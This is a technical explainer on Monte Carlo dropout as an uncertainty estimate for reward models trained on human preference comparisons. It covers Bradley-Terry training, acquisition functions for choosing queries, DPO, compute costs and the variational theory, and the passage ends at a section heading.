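# Monte Carlo dropout as an uncertainty estimate for reward models, and how well it chooses what to ask humans

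## Reward models, human comparisons and kinds of uncertainty

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network's prediction is. It runs one trained network several times on the same input, switching off a different random set of units each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. Researchers have applied it to reward models, networks that score a behaviour or a piece of text according to what people would prefer. Reward models learn from human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. A good uncertainty estimate could identify the cases where a human judgement would improve the network most. Whether the dropout spread is good enough to do this depends partly on how reward models learn.

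### Learning a score from comparisons

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people struggle to give consistent numerical scores. The usual practice is to show them two items and ask which is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this with pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The person could pick a clip, call the pair a tie, or decline to compare them. The researchers then fitted a network to those answers and used its output as the reward for training the agent that controlled the robot or played the game.

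With language models, the two items are normally two answers to the same prompt. The reward model is also a language model, with a small extra layer, called a head, that turns its final internal state into a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard design.

Training needs some link between scores and choices, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies it. Give every item *i* a positive strength $p_i$, and suppose that a judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Now write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is a score that can take any value, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

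$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. They score a video clip by summing the rewards at each of its steps.

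The training procedure then looks for network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the network gave to the rejected answer, so training changes the weights much more when the network is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

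These formulas use only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted probability and loss unchanged. With language models, the added constant can even differ between prompts without any effect, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A raw score of 7 therefore can't be interpreted without other scores to compare it with.

Suppose one network scores answers A and B at 3 and 1, and a second scores them at 13 and 11. Both predict that people will choose A with probability 0.88. The networks agree on the difference between the scores, which is all that comparisons can teach them, but their scores for A are ten points apart, and that gap could be mistaken for high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods on reward models, warns about this problem and adds a training penalty that pulls scores towards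 zero. Christiano and colleagues normalised each network's rewards before averaging them. Another way to avoid the problem is to measure the spread of the score difference, or of the preference probability, instead of the spread of single scores.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people's errors vanish as the gap between two items grows, which is not very realistic for large gaps. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their contractors, so they built in a 10% chance that a person answers at random. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the formula is unnecessary for training a model on the rewards, since that step only needs the items in the right order. That seems right for picking the best answer, but uncertainty estimates depend on the probabilities themselves, so the assumption matters more for them.

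### Dropout and ensembles

Ordinary dropout is a training technique that sets the output of each unit in certain layers to zero with a fixed probability *p*, say 0.1, independently of the other units. It multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1−*p*) to keep the average signal to the next layer unchanged. The random choice of which units to zero is called a mask, and each training step draws a new one. Because any unit may be missing at the next step, the network cannot depend on one fragile combination of units, and it tends to overfit less.

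Dropout is normally turned off at prediction time, so every unit is active and the same input always gives the same output. Christiano and colleagues used dropout this way in some of their tasks, only to reduce overfitting. The only difference in MC dropout is that the random masks stay on at prediction time.

The main alternative to Monte Carlo dropout is an ensemble. Researchers separately train several models, or several output heads on a shared network, and use their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. To make the members differ, researchers in the 2017 experiments trained each one on its own random resample of the comparisons. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started every member from the same pretrained language model, but gave each a new random final layer and randomly weighted each comparison by either 0 or 2 for each member.

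The members of an ensemble are meant to agree where the data determine the answer and disagree where they don't, but the disagreement isn't guaranteed. Members that start out nearly identical and are trained on mostly the same data may all make the same mistake, and then the ensemble looks certain when it shouldn't.

Ensembles also take more compute. Ten full models need ten training runs, and even lighter versions add components to the model. The *RewardUQ* experiments used either 20 small heads on one fixed network or 8 sets of add-on weights (LoRA adapters) that adjust a shared model. Dropout is attractive because it needs only one training run.

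### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the model lacks data (epistemic uncertainty) or because people's answers are inherently unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

A reward model trained only on comparisons between news summaries would have epistemic uncertainty about which of two poems is better. People might all agree on the answer, but the training data contains nothing relevant to it, and some labelled poems would reduce the uncertainty. If instead the model compares a blunt and a gentle reply to a request for advice, and half of all readers prefer each, ten thousand more labels would only confirm the even split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that preference labels are judgements people make under particular instructions, cultural assumptions and time pressure, so two reasonable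 annotators may disagree.

A single network may well output 0.5 in both cases, and that number does not distinguish them. Several predictions can. Let $p_\theta$ be the probability that one version of the model (one ensemble member, or one mask) gives to the first item winning, and let *Y* be the human's answer, 1 or 0. The variance of *Y* then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_\theta(p_\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta[\,p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\,]$$

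The first part is disagreement between versions, which stands for the epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average randomness that each version predicts in the human's answer, which stands for the aleatoric. With just two versions, the poems and the advice might come out like this:

| Pair | Version 1 | Version 2 | Average | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
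| Two poems | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Blunt and gentle advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average and the total are identical in both rows, so only the split shows that the poems are worth labelling and the advice isn't. The split is only as reliable as the versions that produce it. If both versions output 0.5 for the poems, the formula would attribute all the uncertainty to human randomness, even though it came from the model's ignorance.

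Papers on reward models use "uncertainty" to mean either epistemic uncertainty, which MC dropout is meant to estimate, or ambiguity in the human data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each item has one fixed true score and only the human's choice is random, so, as *RewardUQ* points out, any uncertainty about the score itself is epistemic by assumption. Other designs train the network to output a mean and a variance for each reward. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, interprets that variance as ambiguity in the human data, and treats Bayesian reward models, which keep a distribution over the network's weights, as the ones that capture epistemic uncertainty.

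### Choosing what to ask

Active learning means letting the model's current state decide which examples people label next. For comparisons, the loop runs as follows:

1. Train the reward model on the comparisons that already have labels. The first batch is usually random.
2. Collect a pool of candidate pairs that nobody has judged yet.
3. Compute a number for each candidate that estimates how useful its label would be. The formula for this number is the acquisition function.
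4. Send the highest-ranked pairs to people and record which item they prefer.
5. Add the new labels to the data, retrain, and go back to the second step until the budget runs out.

Truong calls this the pool-based setup in the lecture slides *Model-Based Preference Optimization*. In the stream-based alternative, candidates arrive one at a time and the system must decide immediately whether to request a label. Gleave and Irving used a pool. They drew 16 comparisons at random, kept the most promising one, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. In control tasks, the pool changes over time because the clips come from an agent whose behaviour shifts as it trains.

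Christiano and colleagues drew many clip pairs and chose those with the highest variance in predicted preference across the ensemble. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse in some tasks. Kaufmann and colleagues likewise observe that selection by uncertainty often does better than random selection, but that random selection has been surprisingly competitive in some studies. Any selection rule therefore has to do better than random selection to justify the extra computing.

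How much human time a saved label frees up depends on the task. The contractors who judged robot and game clips took 3 to 5 seconds per query, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Comparing text is slower, and Gleave and Irving assume 5 minutes per pair of summaries. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons, roughly the size of one well-known summarisation dataset, would take more than four years of full-time work.

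Needing fewer labels would also leave more time for each one, which could improve their quality. Gleave and Irving cite an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences of each article. The researchers on that project blamed time pressure, saying that hurried labellers rewarded copied sentences because copying was a quick sign of accuracy.

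### Three meanings of "reliable"

When people call an uncertainty estimate reliable, they may mean that it is well calibrated, ranks cases well or is useful. Evidence for one of these properties is weak evidence for the others.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all pairs where the model gives the first item a 0.7 chance of winning, the first item should win about 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. *RewardUQ* applies a similar test to upper and lower bounds on the probability, but it penalises bounds only when the observed frequency falls outside them, so an interval too wide to be useful still passes.

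Ranking is a different test, in which pairs with a larger spread should also have a larger error. The common measure is Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The error is hard to measure because it is the difference between the predicted probability and the true probability that people prefer A, and one human answer doesn't reveal the true probability. Gleave and Irving avoided this problem by training one model on the full dataset and using it in place of the human. They drew labels from that model's probabilities, so they knew the "true" probability for every pair.

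The third meaning, usefulness, is whether the uncertainty estimate reduces the number of labels a reward model needs. Researchers can test this by training one reward model on *n* comparisons that the estimate selected and another on *n* random ones, then measuring both models' accuracy on held-out comparisons. If the first isn't more accurate, the estimate has saved no labels, even if it has other merits.

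A small example shows how calibration can hold while ranking fails. Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers, with the longer answer always listed first. In 75 of the pairs, people prefer the longer answer with probability 0.8, and in the other 25 with probability 0.4. Suppose also that a reward model has learned only that longer answers tend to win, and outputs 0.7 for every pair under every mask. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, because the longer answer wins 70% of the time overall. But its error is 0.1 on the 75 pairs and 0.3 on the 25, while its spread is zero on all of them. The spread therefore can't identify the 25 pairs where the model is most wrong, and using it to pick queries amounts to picking at random.

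*RewardUQ* counts each pair in both directions, as A against B and as B against A, because the order is arbitrary. Exactly half of the resulting outcomes are then wins for the first item, so a model that outputs 0.5 for every pair has zero calibration error, even though its outputs contain no information about human preferences.

The spread can also rank pairs correctly without being calibrated. If the spreads were calibrated, multiplying them all by ten would make their error bars ten times too wide but leave the order unchanged. Even a good ranking may not reduce the number of labels needed, because no selection rule can do much better than choosing pairs at random if all the candidates would improve the model by about the same amount.

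Gleave and Irving's reward models predicted well-calibrated probabilities, but the correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error never exceeded 0.36, so the spread accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. None of their selection methods significantly beat labelling randomly chosen examples. They tested ensembles on a single task, judging summaries, so the result bears on dropout only by analogy.

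## How dropout at prediction time gives a spread and ranks queries

All the variation in MC dropout's predictions comes from the random masks, so the size and meaning of the spread depend heavily on how the masks are set up.

### The procedure

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed the method for neural networks in general. For a reward model and a pool of unlabelled pairs, it runs like this:

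1. Train the reward model on the labelled comparisons with dropout switched on.
2. Freeze the weights, but leave dropout on.
3. Draw a random mask *k* and score both answers with the masked network. Record the difference $d_k = r_A^{(k)} - r_B^{(k)}$ and the preference probability $p_k = \sigma(d_k)$.
4. Repeat with fresh masks until there are *K* differences.
5. Use the average over the masks as the prediction and the variation across them as the uncertainty.
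6. Do this for every candidate pair, and send the pairs with the highest uncertainty to people.

Gal and Ghahramani interpret each dropout mask as a draw from an approximate distribution over networks that could explain the data. Their variance formula also adds a constant for measurement noise. This constant is the same for every input, so it can't change which pair ranks first. When humans compare pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for randomness in their answers.

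### Rate, number of masks and placement

The effect of the dropout rate is easiest to see when dropout acts only on the last hidden layer. Let $z_j$ be the output of unit *j* in that layer and $w_j$ its weight in the final score, so that the reward is the sum of all the $w_j z_j$. Write *q* for the dropout rate, to keep *p* for preference probabilities. Each term becomes zero with probability *q*, and otherwise grows by a factor of 1/(1−*q*). The units drop out independently, so their variances add up:

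$$\text{Var}(r) = \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2 z_j^2$$

The factor in front is about 0.01 at a dropout rate of 1%, 0.11 at 10%, and 1 at 50%. Going from 1% to 10% makes every standard deviation 3.3 times larger with no further training, so a spread of 0.4 can't be interpreted without knowing the dropout rate.

The ranking of pairs depends less on the dropout rate than the size of the spread does. In this simple case, changing the rate multiplies every variance by the same number, so the ranking stays the same as long as the weights do. With dropout in several layers, the effects of dropped units interact, so the variances no longer all scale by the same number and the ranking can change. Training at a different rate can also change the ranking, because it changes the weights.

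*RewardUQ* tested dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and picked the best for each of six base models. The best rate was 0.1 for four of them. That was the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have done better.

Using more masks gives a more precise estimate of the spread. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 41% with 4 masks, 16% with 20, and 7% with 100. These errors matter more for choosing queries than for describing one pair, because the top-ranked pair out of thousands is likely to be one whose spread was overestimated by chance.

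In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown tested how much the number of masks matters. They trained reward models on comparisons between recorded movements of simulated robots, normally with 30 masks, and also tried 15 and 60 on a task with a hopping robot. When they chose queries by vote disagreement (defined below), the robot's final score was 1,034 with 15 masks, 1,054 with 30 and 1,062 with 60. When they chose by information gain, the scores were 1,064, 1,117 and 1,087. Each figure summarises only three training runs, so these differences could easily be noise, but there is no sign that 30 masks were too few.

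Researchers also differ on where they put the dropout. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation puts it before every layer of weights. Shin and colleagues used it only in the last layer, and the dropout method in *RewardUQ* puts it just before the language model's output layer. Late dropout takes much less compute, because everything before it is the same under every mask and has to be computed only once. If the output is also linear, sampling is unnecessary, because the formula above gives the variance exactly.

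The drawback is that the features $z_j$ the network computes for each answer are the same in every dropout pass. Suppose a reward model has never learned to detect whether a proof is valid, and so computes nearly the same features for a valid and an invalid proof. Dropout in the last layer can't reveal that this feature is missing, because it only varies how much weight the existing features get.

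### One mask or two

A comparison involves two answers, and it makes a large difference whether both go through the same masked network. Suppose four masks give these rewards:

| | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2.24 |
| Answer B | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2.24 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each reward varies a lot, but A beats B by exactly 1 under every mask. The model has no doubt about this comparison, at least as far as the masks can show, and always predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.73. The general rule is

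$$\text{Var}(r_A - r_B) = \text{Var}(r_A) + \text{Var}(r_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_A, r_B)$$

Here both variances and the covariance are 5, so the variance of the difference between the two rewards is 5 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 0. Treating the rewards as independent omits the covariance and gives a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16.

Drawing separate masks for A and B has the same effect. Any of A's four rewards could then be compared with any of B's, and A would win in only 10 of the 16 combinations. A pair that every mask ranks the same way would look like one of the most contested in the pool. Even comparing an answer with itself would produce a spread.

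Treating the two rewards as independent can also underestimate the spread of their difference. If A's rewards are 1 and −1 under two masks and B's are −1 and 1, the differences are 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 2. Assuming independence would give only 1.41.

For last-layer dropout, the earlier formula shows exactly what changes. With a shared mask, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j w_j^2\,(z_{A,j} - z_{B,j})^2$$

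whereas with separate masks, the bracket becomes $z_{A,j}^2 + z_{B,j}^2$. A shared mask therefore produces a large spread when the network describes the two answers differently in ways that affect the score. Separate masks produce a large spread whenever the activations are large, even if the answers are nearly identical.

A programmer can easily use separate masks by accident. Ordinary dropout, as Gal and Ghahramani describe it, draws new random zeros for each input, so two answers that go through the network together get different masks unless the programmer prevents it. Shin and colleagues describe passing each trajectory through the network several times but don't say whether the two trajectories in a query share masks.

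Sharing masks doesn't help if a later step discards the covariance. *RewardUQ* writes its training loss with one mask for both answers, but computes a standard deviation for each answer separately and builds an interval of two standard deviations on either side of that answer's mean reward. The upper bound on the probability that A is preferred uses the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lower bound uses the reverse. This is even more cautious than assuming independence, because it assumes the two rewards always err in opposite directions.

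*RewardUQ*'s formula divides by *K*−1 instead of *K*, so in the example above it would give each answer a standard deviation of 2.58. The bounds on the preference probability would then be 0.0001 and 0.99999, although all four masks give 0.73. Bounds like these help avoid overconfidence, but they are a poor basis for deciding which comparison to label.

### Turning the spread into a ranking

Once the differences $d_k$ and probabilities $p_k$ are available, an acquisition function turns them into one number per pair. Let $\bar d$ and $\bar p$ be their averages over the masks, and let *v* be the fraction of masks under which A wins. The entropy of a probability *p* is

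$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

It is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at *p* = 0.5. The unit is the nat, which is the natural-logarithm version of the bit. Five acquisition functions are in common use or follow directly from the definitions so far:

- **Variance of the reward difference:** $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (d_k - \bar d)^2$
- **Variance of the preference probability:** $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2$
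- **Vote disagreement:** $v(1-v)$
- **Predictive entropy:** $H(\bar p)$
- **Information gain (BALD):** $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$

Two pairs are each scored under four dropout masks. Pair A has reward differences of 2, −2, 2 and −2, so each mask predicts a fairly clear winner, but the winner changes from mask to mask. Pair B has differences of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, so every mask predicts nearly even odds.

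| Acquisition function | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the reward difference | 4 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the preference probability | 0.145 | 0.0006 |
| Vote disagreement | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0.33 | 0.001 |

Vote disagreement and predictive entropy both reach their maximum on each pair, so they cannot rank one above the other. The other three measures are more than 200 times higher for Pair A than for the other pair.

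Pair A is the better query if the masks stand for competing hypotheses about what people want. If the two kinds of mask start with equal weight and a person prefers the first answer, Bayes' rule moves the weights from 50–50 to 88–12 for Pair A, but only to 52.5–47.5 for Pair B. Information gain measures how much one answer is expected to shift the weights. Shin and colleagues describe it as highest when the individual hypotheses are confident but disagree strongly, with no clear majority.

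When the hypotheses are dropout masks, researchers respond to a new label by retraining the network and drawing new masks at the same dropout rate, rather than reweighting the existing masks. The disagreement is therefore not guaranteed to shrink by the calculated amount, so information gain with dropout is a heuristic for ranking queries.

Vote disagreement works badly on Pair B because it only counts which option wins under each mask, not by how much. With 30 masks it can also take only 16 different values, so a large pool will contain many ties. Shin and colleagues used it as one of their two selection rules, following the ensemble method of Christiano and colleagues. Unlike information gain, vote disagreement doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 0.05 would turn Pair A into Pair B and remove nearly all of Pair A's information gain, but it wouldn't change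 any votes. Shin and colleagues' version of information gain includes such a multiplier, so someone has to choose a sensible value for it.

Predictive entropy has a different weakness, in that it hardly depends on the spread. It is calculated from the average probability alone, and a single run with dropout switched off would often give nearly the same entropy. If choosing queries by predictive entropy reduces the number of labels needed, that is therefore weak evidence for MC dropout.

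The two variances agree on Pairs A and B but can diverge on pairs with a clear favourite. If the differences are 8, 4, 8 and 4, their variance is 4, just as for Pair A. But every mask gives the first answer at least a 0.98 probability of winning, so the variance of the probability is only 0.00008 and the information gain 0.006. Ranking by the variance of the reward difference would give this pair the same priority for human labelling as Pair A, even though the human's choice is almost certain.

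Information gain and the variance of the preference probability usually produce similar rankings, for a simple reason. When the masks don't disagree by much,

$$\text{information gain} \approx \frac{\text{variance of } p_k}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

For Pair B this gives 0.0012, which matches the exact value. The denominator is largest at $\bar p$ = 0.5 and shrinks as $\bar p$ approaches 0 or 1, so the same amount of disagreement gives a higher information gain for pairs near either end.

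### Models trained by direct preference optimisation

Some language models learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model itself to make preferred answers more probable, and rejected ones less probable, relative to a frozen reference copy. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of one widely used implementation, defines the reward that results as a scaled log-probability ratio:

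$$r(x,y) = \lambda\,\big[\ln P_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x) - \ln P_{\text{copy}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, and λ a constant. $P_{\text{trained}}$ and $P_{\text{copy}}$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference copy assign to the answer. The full derivation has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and so cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The difference between the two answers' rewards goes into the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

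For MC dropout, *RewardUQ* inserts a dropout layer just before the output layer, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It trains the model with that dropout on. At prediction time, it draws 20 dropout masks, computes the log-ratio under each, and takes the standard deviation of the 20 values.

This spread probably grows with the length of the answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms that can vary. How fast the spread grows depends on how the masks affect different tokens. Suppose each token's log-probability varies across masks with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before multiplying by λ, the whole answer then has a standard deviation of:

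| Length of answer | Token effects independent | Token effects all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 10 |
| 400 tokens | 2 | 40 |

We would expect the independent case if each token position gets its own random zeros. The other column shows the extreme possible if one mask applies to the whole answer. In these cases, an answer four times as long has two to four times the spread. The growth could be slower if some effects cancelled out. *RewardUQ* did not measure its spread against answer length, so these figures come from arithmetic, not an experiment.

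Some of this growth in variance with length may be legitimate, because the reward is a sum over tokens and long answers can have larger real differences in reward. Using the same dropout mask for both answers also cancels part of the variation when their text is similar. But ranking pairs by the variance of the reward difference could still push long answers to the top because of length alone. Long answers also take people longer to read, so this selection rule would use more human time per label.

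Hugging Face lists a version of the DPO loss that divides by the number of tokens to counter length bias. Doing the same to the spread would work cleanly only if all the token effects pointed in the same direction. If the effects are independent, the spread per token falls from 0.01 at 100 tokens to 0.005 at 400, so the ranking would now favour short answers.

The reference model poses a separate problem because *RewardUQ*'s formula applies dropout only to the trained model. Before DPO training starts, the two models are identical, so every reward should be zero. But masking only one of them makes the log-ratio vary from one mask to the next, by an amount that depends on how sensitive the text's probability is to dropout. An answer full of rare names might therefore have a large spread unrelated to human preferences. Applying the same mask to both models would remove this effect, but then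 the spread before training would be exactly zero, and the model would appear certain about preferences it has never seen.

### Cost against an ensemble

MC dropout requires only one training run, but it doesn't necessarily take less compute to score candidates than using several models. With dropout throughout the network, scoring an answer with 20 masks takes 20 full passes, the same number as scoring it with 20 models.

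A rough estimate of the computation assumes 60,000 labelled pairs for training, another 60,000 candidate pairs to score, and 20 versions of the model. One pass of the network over one answer counts as one unit of work. A training step on an answer counts as three, because computing the weight changes takes roughly twice as much work as the pass. Training uses each labelled pair once per model.

| Method | Training | Scoring | Total |
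|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate models | 7.2 million | 2.4 million | 9.6 million |
| MC dropout in all layers | 0.36 million | 2.4 million | 2.8 million |
| MC dropout before the output only | 0.36 million | 0.12 million | 0.48 million |
| 20 small heads on one frozen network | 0.12 million | 0.12 million | 0.24 million |

Dropout in all layers takes about 3.5 times less compute than the full ensemble here. Applying dropout only at the end of the network raises the saving to a factor of 20. An ensemble of small heads on a frozen network takes even less compute, because the large network never needs training. MC dropout on a single such head would take about the same amount. Whether dropout saves compute therefore depends on which ensemble it is compared with.

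*RewardUQ* tested the ensemble of heads on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but tested the DPO dropout method only up to 4 billion because of its computing needs. That method fine-tunes the whole language model, and its single training run took more compute than training 20 small heads.

Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run at the same time, so they take no longer than one ordinary prediction. This requires spare hardware. When a large pool of candidates already keeps every processor busy, 20 times as many passes take about 20 times as long.

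The saving in training matters most when the model has to learn between questions. In a small study with six participants, Shin and colleagues couldn't update an ensemble of just seven small networks fast enough to choose each question based on the previous answer. Instead, they asked each participant 100 randomly chosen questions in advance, then used the selection methods to choose from those. A single network with dropout would have had a better chance of updating in time.

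### Dropout is usually off in language model training

All of this assumes that the reward model was trained with dropout, which is often not the case for language models. TRL is an open-source library that many researchers use to train reward models. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, lists a `disable_dropout` setting that is on by default, as does a later copy, *reward trainer*. EasyDeL, another training library, also disables dropout by default, both for reward models and for DPO. Its code comments describe this as "Recommended for reward models" because it makes behaviour more deterministic.

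We can't tell from the defaults how a particular model was trained, because users can change the setting and companies with their own training code may not use these libraries at all. Hugging Face's example of training a reward model with LoRA adapters also sets a dropout rate of 0.1 inside the adapters, and the documentation doesn't make clear whether the general switch turns that off too. Still, a downloaded reward model may never have been trained with dropout.

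The mistake can be hard to notice. If all the dropout rates in a model are zero, running it 20 times in training mode produces no error message. Every run gives the same score, so the spread is zero for every pair, which looks like perfect confidence.

To get a spread from a model trained without dropout, one can retrain it with dropout, as *RewardUQ* did when it added its own layer, or add dropout only at prediction time, which researchers call dropout injection. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposed dropout injection for networks that are impractical to retrain. Earlier work had found that the best dropout rate at prediction time is the one used in training, but that rate is zero for a network trained without dropout. The 2019 paper instead picks the rate after training, by finding the one that makes the correct labels in a dataset most probable.

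Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, compared injection with ordinary MC dropout on eight standard datasets where a small network predicts a number, trying 15 dropout rates between 0.001 and 0.5. They also tested injection on five datasets where a larger network counts the people in an image.

They found a trade-off between accuracy and the size of the spread. At very low dropout rates, the predictions stayed accurate, but the spread was far too small compared with the actual errors. Higher rates widened the spread but eventually made the predictions worse, because the network had not been trained with units missing. In the crowd-counting network, the error rose so steeply that they had to keep the rates between 0.001 and 0.01.

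Their solution is to keep the rate low and multiply the variance by a constant. They compute the constant on held-out examples with known answers, as the average ratio of squared error to variance:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n - \hat y_n)^2}{\hat\sigma_n^2}$$

Here $y_n$ is the correct value, $\hat y_n$ the prediction, and $\hat\sigma_n^2$ the variance across masks. If the squared errors are typically 50 times the variances, *C* is about 50.

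With this correction, injection did at least as well as ordinary MC dropout on most of the small datasets. Ledda and colleagues attributed this partly to their networks being so small that training with dropout made them worse. On crowd counting, the corrected spread was still poorly calibrated in most cases. The observed frequencies differed from the expected ones by more than 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the researchers adjusted the constant a second time to improve calibration.

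The correction isn't necessary when picking queries by the variance of the reward difference, because it doesn't change the order of the pairs. For the same reason, it can't fix a bad order. Injected dropout measures how much a score changes when units are removed from a network that was trained with all of them. The score may change more where training data were sparse, but nothing in the training ensures that it does.

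Information gain does need the right scale, which is harder to set for reward models than for crowd counters. Computing *C* requires the true value for each example, and nobody knows the true reward of an answer. Human comparisons can't easily replace these values, because the probability that a model assigns to a single human choice is the average $\bar p$, whatever the spread around it. Four masks that give 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 predict the same even split as four that all give 0.5, so one label per pair fits both equally well. Held-out comparisons can check whether the average prediction is calibrated, but they give little direct evidence about how far apart the masks' predictions should be.

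## Theory: what the dropout spread approximates

Comparisons give little direct evidence about how far apart the masks' predictions should be, so the main reason to trust the spread has to come from theory. Gal and Ghahramani argued that dropout training is already a form of approximate Bayesian inference, and that the variation across masks therefore approximates a Bayesian's uncertainty about the network's weights. Later papers dispute several steps of this argument, and some of their objections matter much more than others for choosing comparisons.

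### The variational argument

Bayesian inference starts from a prior *p*(*W*), a probability distribution over the network's weights *W* before seeing any data. The data *D* turn it into a posterior *p*(*W* | *D*), which favours the weights that explain the data well. A prediction then averages over the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,W)\,p(W\mid D)\,dW$$

Where the data leave very different weights plausible, the predictions of those weights disagree, and this disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, so Gal and Ghahramani replace it with a distribution that is easy to sample:

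1. They start from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Approximating it with a finite number of random features turns it into a neural network with one hidden layer and a normal prior on its weights. Stacking several gives a deeper network.
2. They define a substitute distribution *g*(*W*). Each layer has a fixed weight matrix *M*, and every column of *M* becomes zero with probability *q*, the dropout rate. One draw from *g* is therefore one dropout mask, and at a given rate the only adjustable numbers are the entries of *M*.
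3. They choose *M* to bring *g* as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This is called variational inference, and it amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\int g(W)\log p(y_n\mid x_n,W)\,dW+\text{KL}\big(g(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big)$$

4. The first term measures how badly the masked networks fit the *N* training examples, averaged over all masks. They estimate it with a single random mask per example. The second term keeps *g* close to the prior, and for large layers it comes out roughly as a multiple of the squared weights.
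5. After rescaling, the objective becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(y_n,\hat y_n)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert M_i\rVert^2$$

Here *E* is the ordinary training loss and $\hat y_n$ is the output of the masked network. This is dropout training with weight decay, the standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero, so training a network this way already performs the variational inference.

The match fixes how strong the weight decay should be. Let τ be the precision of the measurements (one divided by the noise variance), and let the prior give each weight a variance of 1/ℓ². Then

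$$\lambda=\frac{(1-q)\,\ell^2}{2N\tau}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_k-\bar y)^2$$

The second formula gives the predictive variance, which is the noise variance plus the variance across *K* masks. With 10,000 examples, a dropout rate of 0.1, ℓ = 1 and a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, the noise variance is 2.2. If we add another 10,000 examples without changing the weight decay, it rises to 4.4, even though the measurements are no noisier. So the theory only makes sense if weight decay decreases in inverse proportion to the size of the dataset.

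For classification, Gal and Ghahramani set τ to 1 and use the usual classification loss. The Bradley-Terry loss is the two-option version of that loss, so the argument also applies to reward models. Each draw from *g* must score both answers with the same mask, because the likelihood of a comparison is defined for a single set of weights.

A reward model with dropout only before its last layer corresponds to a much narrower *g*, which treats every earlier weight as known exactly.

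### What the formula measures in a reward model

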